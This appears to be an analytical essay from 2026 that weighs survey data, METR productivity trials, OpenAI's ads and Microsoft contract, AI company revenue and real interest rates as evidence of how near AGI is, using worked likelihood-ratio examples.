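In the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Scott Alexander, a doctor who co-wrote *AI 2027*, cites a study from about the same time in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. He says this fits what he sees among his colleagues in San Francisco. A sixfold difference is too large to put down to interpretation. Some of it may come from counting doctors who have ever asked ChatGPT about a patient instead of those who do so as part of their practice, and some from who answered each survey, so a better survey could settle the disagreement.

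Alexander mainly argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the wrong adopters. Their essay relied on tools such as sepsis-prediction programs, which a hospital has to choose, buy, install and train its staff to use. A doctor with a phone can consult a chatbot without asking the hospital. Alexander therefore expects the boldest users to determine how quickly AI is adopted, and cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. He also doubts that hours of use measure importance, since Amazon transformed shopping even though people spend only a few minutes a week on it.

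He then narrows the claim to the AI companies, the government and the armed forces, the adopters who matter most in *AI 2027*. If AI companies use AI to build better AI, the scenario hardly depends on whether dentists and estate agents are slow to follow. This is the stronger half of his reply, because the statistics about lawyers and doctors count anyone who uses AI at all, an objection Narayanan and Kapoor had already made.

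### What the surveys of 2026 found

The main official source on AI use by American businesses is a survey that the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share of businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023, when the question first appeared, to about 10 percent by late 2025. The Bureau then changed the question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in "any" business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent. Joining the two series would make this change in wording look like a sudden rise in adoption.

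The share of firms using AI has grown since then, to 19.8 percent in early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and to 24.6 percent by early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's summary of the same survey. Health care and social assistance was above average at 27.6 percent, though a clinic that drafts one email with a chatbot counts the same as one that uses AI for diagnosis.

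Large businesses are further ahead. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates that about 41 percent of those with at least 250 employees now use AI, up from about 30 percent in February. An apparent decline in large firms' AI use, shown in a widely shared chart from September 2025, did not last. The next results may be harder to compare because the Census Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October, as required by an executive order.

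Other surveys give much higher figures. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. Those data come from Ramp, which handles business spending, and its customers are probably keener on new software than most businesses.

Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three surveys from the end of 2025:

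- 18 percent of firms used AI (the Census survey).
- 41 percent of workers used generative AI at work (the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks individuals).
- 78 percent of workers were at firms that used AI (the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which asks executives).

Allen thinks the biggest reason the surveys differ is what each one counts. In the US, 57 percent of firms have fewer than five employees, but firms with at least 250 employees provide more than half of the jobs. A survey that counts firms therefore gives a lower adoption rate than one that counts workers.

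This can't be the whole explanation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights the Bureau's survey by employment and gets 32 percent, which closes less than a quarter of the gap between 18 and 78 percent. The rest must come from something else. Allen mentions several possible causes, including how executives understand the question, how much they know, and a wish to look modern.

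Use is also shallow. The same working paper found that 57 percent of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and that 66 percent used it only to help people with tasks, so at most about a third had handed any task over entirely. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that more than 80 percent of occupations had at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but fewer than 3 percent of job tasks had at least half of workers using it for them. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The executives averaged 1.5 hours a week with it, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

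Surveys give conflicting results on whether AI use at work is still rising. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, reports that two of the three surveys it follows show continued growth towards 50 percent of workers, while the third shows a fall.

### One survey, several speeds

In the Real-Time Population Survey, the same kind of people answer several questions about AI, so the results show how much measured adoption depends on what one counts. The first three rows below are Allen's figures for November 2025. The last row is for the first quarter of 2026 and comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* by Bick, Blandin and Deming, who run the survey.

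| Measure | Level | Rise over a year | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI at work | 40.7% | 9.7 points | 31% |
| Workers who used it in the past week | 35.2% | 8.9 points | 34% |
| Workers who used it every day of that week | 12% | 2.9 points | 32% |
| Share of all work hours that it saved | 2.2% | 0.5 points | 33% |

Access would rank above all of these, at 78 percent, but the executives' survey measured it only once, so nobody knows how fast it grew. Output would rank lowest. The hours saved are roughly an upper limit on the extra output they produce, because some people will spend those hours on something other than work.

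People can accurately cite the same survey to argue that adoption is fast or that it is slow. The share of people using AI rose by almost ten percentage points in a year, while the share of hours saved rose by half a point.

However, the growth rates in the last column are nearly identical. The main disagreement is about what happens next. The hours saved will reach 10 percent of all work in about 14 years if they keep rising by half a percentage point a year, or in about five years if they keep growing by a third each year. One year of data isn't enough to tell which is right, and the hours saved dipped in the third quarter of 2025.

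The table does contain a clue. Dividing the hours saved in late 2025 by the share of workers using AI gives the saving per user:

2.0% ÷ 40.7% ≈ 5%, or about two hours in a 40-hour week

Users and hours saved both grew by about a third, so the saving per user hardly changed, even though the models improved a great deal. If each user saves 5 percent of their work hours, AI would save only 5 percent of all work hours even if every worker used it. To reach 10 percent, people would have to use it more deeply, which is the stage that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow. This is some of the best evidence for their view, but people are estimating their own savings, and the data end in March 2026, before the year's most capable models came out.

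### Do programmers work faster with AI?

Programmers adopted AI early, so they are a good group in which to look for deeper use. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found in a randomised trial at METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, that it isn't safe to rely on programmers' own estimates.

The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

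The developers' tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

The trial was small, and the slowdown could plausibly have been from 2 to 39 percent. The developers also knew their projects unusually well, so AI had less to contribute than it would have on unfamiliar code. Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings or that later models won't help. The more lasting finding is the gap of about 40 percentage points between what the developers believed and what happened, because most evidence of AI's benefits consists of what people believe.

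METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new developers. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18 percent for the original developers and 4 percent for the new ones, but both results are consistent with no effect. In an outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 6 percent overall, and by 12 percent on tasks where the developers had expected it to help substantially.

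METR thinks these numbers are probably too low, because the developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to take part. The refusals are evidence of adoption, but weaker evidence of productivity, since the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them.

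Between February and April 2026, METR then surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed their work (METR, 2026). The median answer was that they did tasks three times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. The difference makes sense if people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an attractive dashboard for their data. Respondents estimated that AI had let them produce 1.3 times as much value in March 2025, although METR's first trial measured a slowdown at about that time in a different group of people. METR's staff, who know about that trial, reported the smallest gains.

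Data on code itself show a similar gap between activity and results. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports that CircleCI, a company that runs automatic tests on software, found teams running 59 percent more of its workflows, while the median team's activity on its main branch, the shared version of its code, fell by 7 percent. If writing code gets faster and checking it doesn't, unchecked code piles up. AI agents were also doing less of the world's programming than the enthusiasm might suggest. In February 2026, METR put Claude Code's share of changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, at about 4 percent. That is a lot for a single product about a year old, but far below the 62 percent of programmers who already said they used AI in a survey that Alexander cites.

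### Matching measures to claims

Alexander says that AI appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever. The right way to test this is to compare the share of people who use AI with the share who used earlier technologies at the same age. Forty percent of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more than a free chatbot and that people may have spent more hours using their computers. They are right that the comparison is unfair as a measure of how deeply people adopted each technology, but generative AI still reached a larger share of people sooner. By May 2026, 62 percent of American adults used it.

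Testing Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will transform the economy over decades requires evidence about hours saved, reorganised firms and output. So far this evidence fits their view, but it does little to refute *AI 2027*. Both camps had agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could match top humans, so both should have expected modest effects on the economy in 2026. The evidence would favour Narayanan and Kapoor more strongly if AI became able to do most office work and the share of hours saved still grew by only half a percentage point a year.

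National surveys are least useful for testing the claim that matters most to *AI 2027*, that AI will speed up AI research. A few thousand people at a handful of companies could do that without changing the Census Bureau's figure by a tenth of a percent. METR's trials are more relevant because they involve skilled programmers, but open-source volunteers don't have the latest internal models or vast amounts of computing power. People at the AI companies do, so the best evidence on this claim has to come from there.

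## What does the behaviour of AI companies show about how near AGI is?

Outsiders can see what an AI company sells, but not much of what happens inside it. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would put advertisements in ChatGPT. Some people concluded that the company's leaders didn't expect AGI soon, while others concluded only that building AGI is expensive.

### "Why would you bother with ads then?"

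The computer scientist Cal Newport had already made a similar argument in October 2025, in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* OpenAI had just released Sora, an app for making short AI-generated videos and watching other people's. Newport wrote that a company that still expected its technology to run large parts of the economy soon "wouldn't be seeking to make a quick buck" from ads beside fake videos of historical figures wrestling. He said it also wouldn't be thinking about offering erotica to adults, as Sam Altman had been the week before. He thought OpenAI had spent tens of billions of dollars on what it hoped would be the most consequential invention in modern history, and had instead built something impressive that couldn't transform the world by itself.

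Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said something similar at Davos a few days after the ads announcement. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz (2026) repeated to him a social media joke that AI companies can't be anywhere near AGI if their business model is advertising. Hassabis replied, "I think those are tells," and asked why you would "bother with ads" if AGI is around the corner.

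Hassabis isn't in the far camp. He told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away, and in June he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity". He directed his question at people who say that AGI will arrive in a year or two. He also competes with OpenAI. Google pays for his research and earns most of its money from advertising.

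Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends less on what anyone sincerely believes. They think AI companies are reluctantly accepting that they must build useful products and help people adopt them, instead of building AGI and counting on it to remove every obstacle. They see GPT-5 as a good example of developers turning from models to products, since its main improvement for everyday users was choosing the right model for them. OpenAI also sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on things like personalised advice about pesticides.

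They may well be right, but their point is about diffusion and could hold whether AGI is near or far. It would be odd for anyone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's other views to treat the engineers as evidence that OpenAI has given up on AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has to learn much of what it needs from real work. If so, a company that badly wanted AGI would have good reason to send engineers to farms.

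OpenAI's past statements give some support to the far camp. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) quotes the company's 2019 statement that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". According to the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI Business Models* (2024), OpenAI had no business model before ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, and its leaders expected AGI to bring the profits.

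Altman's view of advertising changed too. At Harvard in May 2024, he said that he hated ads, found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", and thought of ads as "a last resort for us", according to SmarterX. In a later interview quoted by Search Engine Land, he said he thought there probably was "some cool ad product" that would be good for users. By the time OpenAI announced the ads, it had projected in internal documents that it would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026, according to NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). OpenAI presumably turned to its last resort because it needs money, but it may need the money to try to build AGI.

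### Paying for the research

OpenAI gives this explanation itself. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) limits the ads to users of the free version and the $8-a-month plan, and describes advertising as "always in support" of the mission to make AGI benefit everyone. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, defended the decision at Davos by saying that AGI should benefit everyone and not only the people "who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026).

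Altman had put this more bluntly when people criticised Sora. He wrote on X that OpenAI mostly needed capital to build AI that can do science, and that "almost all of our research effort" went into AGI. He added that it was also nice to make people smile and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need". *OpenAI staff grapples with the company's social media push* reports that some former employees accept the general argument, at least in theory, because ChatGPT helps pay for research and gets the technology to many people.

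The sums make this believable. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025, spent an estimated $9 billion or more on computing, and was planning $115 billion of capital spending by 2029. The ads started in February 2026, and by the end of August they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) gives a rate of $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. The $3 billion rate may not last into January, but even $2 billion is about a fifth of OpenAI's estimated computing spending in 2025.

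A business that brings in this much within a year of launch is worth building even for someone who expects AGI in two or three years. Hassabis's question therefore has a fairly simple answer, which is that companies have bills to pay before AGI arrives.

OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. It declared an internal "code red" on 2 December 2025, about six weeks before it announced the ads, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. By then, Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on benchmarks. A company that believes AGI is close has especially strong reason to worry about running out of money just before a rival builds it.

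AI companies may also gain more than money from their users. In *Why is OpenAI releasing products like Sora and Atlas*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one person suggested that OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, produces data on AI acting on users' behalf that would help train more capable agents. Another suggestion was that popular products justify building data centres that researchers can use later.

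Others in the discussion sided with the far camp. One thought the simplest explanation was that progress was stalling. On this view, OpenAI could have chased users' attention since 2023, and did so in 2025 only because its better options had failed. Later results count against this explanation. Over the following year, the top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to 100 percent, and Levent Alpöge and Claude together proved the Riemann hypothesis. Whatever Sora showed about OpenAI's finances, it was not a sign that the technology had stopped improving.

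The near camp's reading also fits what OpenAI has said about how AGI will arrive. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company now expects continuous small improvements instead of one dramatic moment, which would make it reasonable to sell each improvement along the way.

### Companies that don't run ads

The companies whose leaders expect AGI soonest are not consistently the least interested in ads, so ads don't reveal what leaders believe. Storyboard18's *Why Google and Anthropic Are Resisting Ads in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that both companies expressed reservations about ads in their assistants. Yet Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects very capable AI much sooner than Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis does, as Fortune reported from Davos. Sam Altman's expectations are closer to Amodei's, but his company, OpenAI, is the only one of the three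 with ads.

The companies' finances explain the pattern better. Google already has an enormous advertising business outside its chatbot, and Anthropic sells mainly to other businesses, while OpenAI has a vast number of users who pay nothing. Hassabis suggested this himself that week, in an interview quoted in Feedbagel's *AI Lab Leaders Exchange Criticism at Davos World Economic Forum*: "Maybe they feel they need to make more revenue." Three companies are too few to establish much, but their behaviour doesn't support the idea that a company's use of ads reflects its beliefs about AGI.

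Many observers had also expected the ads. The investment firm a16z (2026) called them "news-that-isn't-actually-news" because OpenAI had hired Fidji Simo, who had built advertising businesses at Facebook and Instacart, and because the analyst Ben Thompson had been predicting ads almost since ChatGPT launched. These observers could predict the ads without having a view about AGI.

Then OpenAI closed Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported in March that the company wanted to narrow its focus, and that the app used a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it. If launching Sora was a sign that OpenAI's leaders didn't expect AGI soon, closing it to save computing power should be a sign that they did. But the closure is also consistent with their not expecting AGI soon. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) pointed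 out that Sora was unprofitable and legally risky, and that OpenAI was still testing ads, which might impress investors.

Either reading of Sora's closure is reasonable, but the launch and the closure shouldn't both be counted as signs that AGI is far, or both as signs that it is near. An event can lower the probability of something only if the absence of that event would have raised it, so anyone who would have drawn the same conclusion whatever OpenAI did with Sora has no evidence from it about how near AGI is.

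### From what a company does to whether AGI is near

The far camp's argument has to infer what a company's leaders believe from what the company does, and then infer whether those beliefs are right. An example with invented numbers shows how much these two steps can weaken the evidence.

Suppose that a company like OpenAI would run ads with probability 0.6 if its leaders expect AGI soon, and 0.9 if they don't. Suppose also that its leaders would expect AGI soon with probability 0.8 if it really is near, and 0.5 if it is far, because they are well informed but prone to optimism. Then:

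probability of ads if AGI is near = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

probability of ads if AGI is far = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75

The likelihood ratio is 0.66 divided by 0.75, or 0.88. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that AGI was near should lower that to about 47 percent.

The ads should change the same person's view of the leaders by more than that, lowering the probability that the leaders expect AGI soon from 65 percent to about 55 percent. So Newport could be partly right about what OpenAI's leaders expect and still have very little evidence about how near AGI is.

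Changing one assumption at a time shows what would make the ads stronger evidence:

| Assumption | Likelihood ratio | A 50 percent belief becomes |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.88 | 47% |
| Leaders who expect AGI soon hardly ever run ads (0.06 instead of 0.6) | 0.48 | 32% |
| Leaders are always right about whether AGI is near | 0.67 | 40% |
| Leaders are as likely to expect AGI soon if it is far as if it is near | 1 | 50% |

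The ads would be fairly strong evidence if a company that expected AGI soon would almost never run them. Newport seems to assume this, but it is hard to believe of a company that expects to lose $14 billion.

The last row is a problem for some people in the far camp. If AI executives have no idea when AGI will arrive, nobody can learn about AGI from their private beliefs, so it is inconsistent to dismiss their forecasts as worthless but treat their product strategy as valuable evidence of what they really think. People in the near camp who cite the executives' predictions as evidence must also give some weight to signs that the executives don't believe them. Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic is a reason to think that their real beliefs carry some information.

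Ads could even be evidence that AGI is near. Hassabis warned that rushing ads into an assistant could damage users' trust, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026). If he is right, ads bring in money now but reduce trust later, which makes more sense for someone who thinks AGI will change everything in three years than for someone who hopes to run an ordinary consumer business for thirty. Swapping the 0.6 and the 0.9 to reflect this gives a likelihood ratio of 1.12 and raises the 50 percent belief to 53.

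The calculation leaves out one way that ads could be evidence about AGI regardless of what anyone believes. If OpenAI's models could already do a large share of the world's work, the company could presumably make far more by selling that work than by selling ads. Its choice to sell ads is therefore a sensible reason to think that the models of 2025 couldn't do that much work. But the *AI 2027* team didn't think they could either, and the ads are little evidence about the models of 2028.

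### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI chose to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft instead of building products. For years, under their contract, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

The charter's phrase about outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work" is much too vague for a contract worth billions. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a definition that was easier to measure. Under it, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

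Hanna and Bender treat this as evidence that definitions of AGI mostly suit the financial arrangements of the people using them. The definition is strange, since Google's search engine has made far more than $100 billion in profit and nobody thinks it is AGI. But lawyers often replace a vague idea with a number that accountants can check, so such a contract doesn't show what anyone at OpenAI thinks intelligence is.

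Until October 2025 only OpenAI could decide that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it might do so prematurely, according to Fortune (2025). The companies then revised the agreement. OpenAI (2025) announced these terms, among others:

- An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.
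- OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft could pursue AGI by itself or with other partners.

*OpenAI has an AGI problem* explains that Microsoft was in a strong position because OpenAI needed its approval to restructure, and could have lost as much as $10 billion if it hadn't done so by the end of the year. The near camp can point out that Microsoft, which knows OpenAI's technology better than almost any other outsider, used some of this strength to secure rights that matter only if AGI arrives by 2032. This shows that Microsoft took the possibility seriously, but not that it thought AGI likely, since people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

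In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contractual definition of AGI had not changed. Two months later they made it irrelevant when OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the percentage as 20. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer had any effect.

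This deal is more interesting as evidence than the ads, because its value to OpenAI depended on when AGI would arrive. Under the earlier terms, the payments would end only when the panel verified AGI. Under the new terms, OpenAI has to pay through 2030 whatever happens, but has no announced obligation after that. Suppose, again with invented figures and ignoring the cap, that OpenAI earns $100 billion in each year from 2029 onwards. If the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2028, the earlier terms would have saved OpenAI $40 billion by the end of 2030. If the panel had still not verified AGI at the end of 2030, the earlier terms would have cost OpenAI another $20 billion a year until it did.

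So OpenAI gave up savings it would have made if AGI came early in return for savings if AGI came late. The far camp could reasonably say that a company that doubts AGI is close would do this. The deal is better evidence than the ads, but there are other explanations for it. OpenAI may have expected AGI but doubted that it could convince the panel. It also gained the freedom to sell its products through any cloud company, which may have been worth more than the clause. Microsoft signed the agreement too, so if the new payment terms suggest that OpenAI thinks AGI is far, they also suggest that Microsoft thinks it is near.

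Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September. According to Siegler, he said then that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Tech Trenches, a newsletter by a working programmer, counts 129 days between the amended deal and Brockman's welcome. It also notes that OpenAI's launch materials left out GDPval, the company's test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations and the test closest to the charter's definition of AGI. The newsletter presents the dates as a sequence and doesn't claim to know the motive.

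By September 2026, no contract required anyone to check whether Brockman was right. But OpenAI had a financial incentive to declare AGI earlier, while the clause was in force, because doing so could have released it from obligations to Microsoft. This counts against the idea that OpenAI waited to use the word "AGI" until it had no contractual consequences. OpenAI never declared AGI while the clause was in force, even though it didn't need a panel's agreement before October 2025. This is weak evidence that the company doesn't claim AGI whenever that would be profitable, though fear of a lawsuit would explain its restraint just as well.

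### Is talk of AGI just marketing?

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that the promise of AGI is central to how AI companies attract investment. Because AGI always seems close but never arrives, investors keep funding data centres. The institute argues that even warnings that AGI could destroy humanity help the companies, because they make flawed products look enormously powerful. It also argues that governments get an excuse to do nothing about the harm AI already causes.

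Some people inside the industry partly agree. Late in 2025 Altman told Kantrowitz he wished everyone could agree that the world had "whooshed by" AGI and was moving on to superintelligence. Hassabis responded, "I'm sure he does wish that, but absolutely not," and added that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term for commercial gain. Siegler thinks it has already become one, and that Brockman was simply using it that way.

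AI companies benefit when people believe that AGI is near, and their leaders know this. But critics sometimes exaggerate what the companies claim. The AI Now Institute says that AI firms "constantly assert" that AGI is months or weeks away, which does not fairly describe Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years.

Self-interest doesn't make a claim false, though. A drug company profits when people believe that its drugs work, and some of them do, so it makes sense to ignore its advertisements and look at the trials. If a chief executive would say that AGI is near whether or not it was, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence either way. Someone who becomes more confident that AGI is far after hearing a self-interested prediction is mistaken, unless the speaker's interest was their only reason for taking AGI seriously.

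The AI Now Institute also cites evidence about the technology itself, a survey in which 76 percent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is the right kind of argument because it doesn't depend on companies' commercial interests. But the survey dates from early 2025, before most of the progress of the past two years, and its result doesn't imply that AGI is far. Hassabis, for example, suspects that AGI needs one or two more big breakthroughs and still expects it within a decade.

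People also often believe in what they sell. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman says that before he helped found OpenAI, he already believed that building AGI and making it a force for good would be one of the most impactful things anybody could do. He may well mean it, though a sincere founder can still exaggerate to investors. However, his statement is about how important AGI would be, not when it will come.

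Self-interest is also a reason to discount the explanations that the near camp favours. Altman would say that OpenAI needs money for AGI if it were true, but he would also say so if he had quietly decided to run an ordinary technology company. The same applies to Friar's statement.

### What would be costly to fake?

An action is good evidence of a belief if it would be a bad idea for anyone who didn't hold the belief. By this standard, some of the actions people cite are almost no evidence at all. Michael Parekh's newsletter reported that OpenAI renamed its product organisation "AGI Deployment" in March 2026, but a company loses nothing by choosing that name even if it doesn't believe AGI is near.

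The near camp prefers to point to how companies use their own AI. In *AI 2027*, the leading company keeps its best models to itself and uses them to speed up its research. Real companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. Holding a model back can be expensive, because the company gives up sales and its researchers use computing power that could serve customers. But a company might also hold a model back because it is dangerous or too expensive to run, or because rivals could copy it. The delay is evidence of a belief in near AGI only if the company is using the model for valuable research in the meantime.

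Automating research is harder to explain away. Siegler reports that Aidan Clark of OpenAI said Astra was the company's largest training run and the first release for which earlier models played a significant role in supervising the training. Siegler thinks this could be far more important than Brockman's announcement. The claim is easy to make, but acting on it is risky, because bad supervision could have ruined a run that used more than 100,000 chips. If Clark's description is accurate, OpenAI trusts its AI with part of its most expensive work. This doesn't settle the main dispute, which is about what happens once AI can do all of AI research.

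The most useful figure, ideally checked by an outsider, would be the share of a company's computing power that goes to research done by AI. A large share would mean the company was turning away paying customers because it expected the research to be worth more. Companies spend much more on data centres, but they can use those to serve customers if AGI doesn't arrive, so building them is a less specific bet on AGI.

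Hiring could also be informative. A company that stopped recruiting researchers because it expected AI to do their jobs within two years would fall behind its rivals if it was wrong. Few executives would take that risk just to impress investors.

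## What do revenue, investment and market prices show?

Customers, lenders and shareholders also stake money on AI, and much of the data on this is public. Both camps cite it, but most of the figures measure how much people will pay for AI products, not when AGI will arrive.

### Revenue

In 2025 a sceptic on an internet forum argued that AI companies' own revenue projections were evidence against near AGI. OpenAI reportedly expected $100 billion to $120 billion in 2029, and Anthropic expected $34.5 billion in 2027, both less than the roughly $250 billion a year Microsoft already took in. The sceptic expected something "far scarier" from companies on the verge of AGI.

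A defender replied that revenue would lag behind capability. The defender expected it to grow two- to fourfold a year for the next few years, mostly from areas with few barriers, especially programming. Once AI could help with AI research, companies might use their computing power for that instead of serving more customers, and revenue would rise sharply only afterwards. The defender also suggested that OpenAI had kept its 2029 figure low because investors wouldn't believe a higher one. The sceptic asked whether that meant OpenAI was telling the truth when it said AGI would come soon and lying when it said the opposite.

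At least one of the projections was far too low. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion by the end of July 2026, almost twice what the company had projected for 2027. OpenAI's was over $40 billion. Their combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August. By Todd's count, it reached $100 billion in July, whereas superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Even *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026.

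OpenAI's 2029 projection was for OpenAI alone, so the two companies' combined revenue doesn't mean that it came true three years early. "Annualised" revenue is also a generous measure. It is roughly the last month's revenue multiplied by 12, as Peers explains in *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*. A company whose monthly revenue rose steadily from $1 billion in January to $5 billion in July would report a rate of $60 billion, though it had taken in only $21 billion over those seven months. The two companies' figures aren't quite comparable, because when customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts everything they pay, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Axios (2026) reported another estimate from July that put the combined rate at about $120 billion, which, like the other figures here, is revenue rather than profit.

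The sceptic's argument from slow projections is therefore much weaker, but the comparison with Microsoft still works. If $100 billion in 2029 would have been too little to suggest AGI, $105 billion in 2026 is too little as well. If anything should change someone's mind, it is the speed of growth. You and Bye point out that the two companies' revenue is about a thousandth of the world economy, and that if it tripled every year, it would equal the whole world economy in about six years. They call this a very naive calculation and not a reasonable forecast. It does show that within six years, either growth slows down a lot or AI transforms the economy.

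They don't know whether coding agents, which became much more useful in late 2025, caused a single spurt of growth or whether each new level of capability will open a new market. A single spurt followed ChatGPT's launch, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in one year and then only threefold in the next. There are faint signs that growth is slowing. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, and Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion by the end of the year may be too high.

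Revenue would also keep growing for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow, because more people would find uses for the existing ones. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept the figures without changing their view. If the defender can explain low revenue under near AGI by saying companies are busy with research, and high revenue by saying AI is useful, then revenue can't count as evidence for near AGI. The defender did make one testable forecast, that revenue would grow two- to fourfold a year, and it grew faster than that.

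### If AGI were near, would anyone save?

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to test what investors believe about AI. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be ten times richer in 2035, and none if they expect AI to have killed everyone by then. If enough people expected either outcome, few would want to lend, borrowers would have to offer more, and real rates would rise. Share prices can't serve as the same kind of test, because prosperity might raise them and extinction would make them worthless.

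The standard equation for this is

r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth rate. ρ measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, and σ measures how much they want to keep their consumption steady over time. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, ordinary growth of 2 percent gives

1% + 1 × 2% = 3%

and growth of 30 percent, a common benchmark for an economy that AI has transformed, gives

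1% + 1 × 30% = 31%

Danger works through ρ. A 5 percent chance of extinction each year would add about five percentage points to the rate.

Nobody is certain of either outcome, so Chow and colleagues built a model that weighs the possibilities. The economy grows at 1.8 percent a year until transformative AI arrives. At that point there is an 85 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent and a 15 percent chance that humanity dies out. The model then gives the effect on the 30-year real interest rate:

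| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

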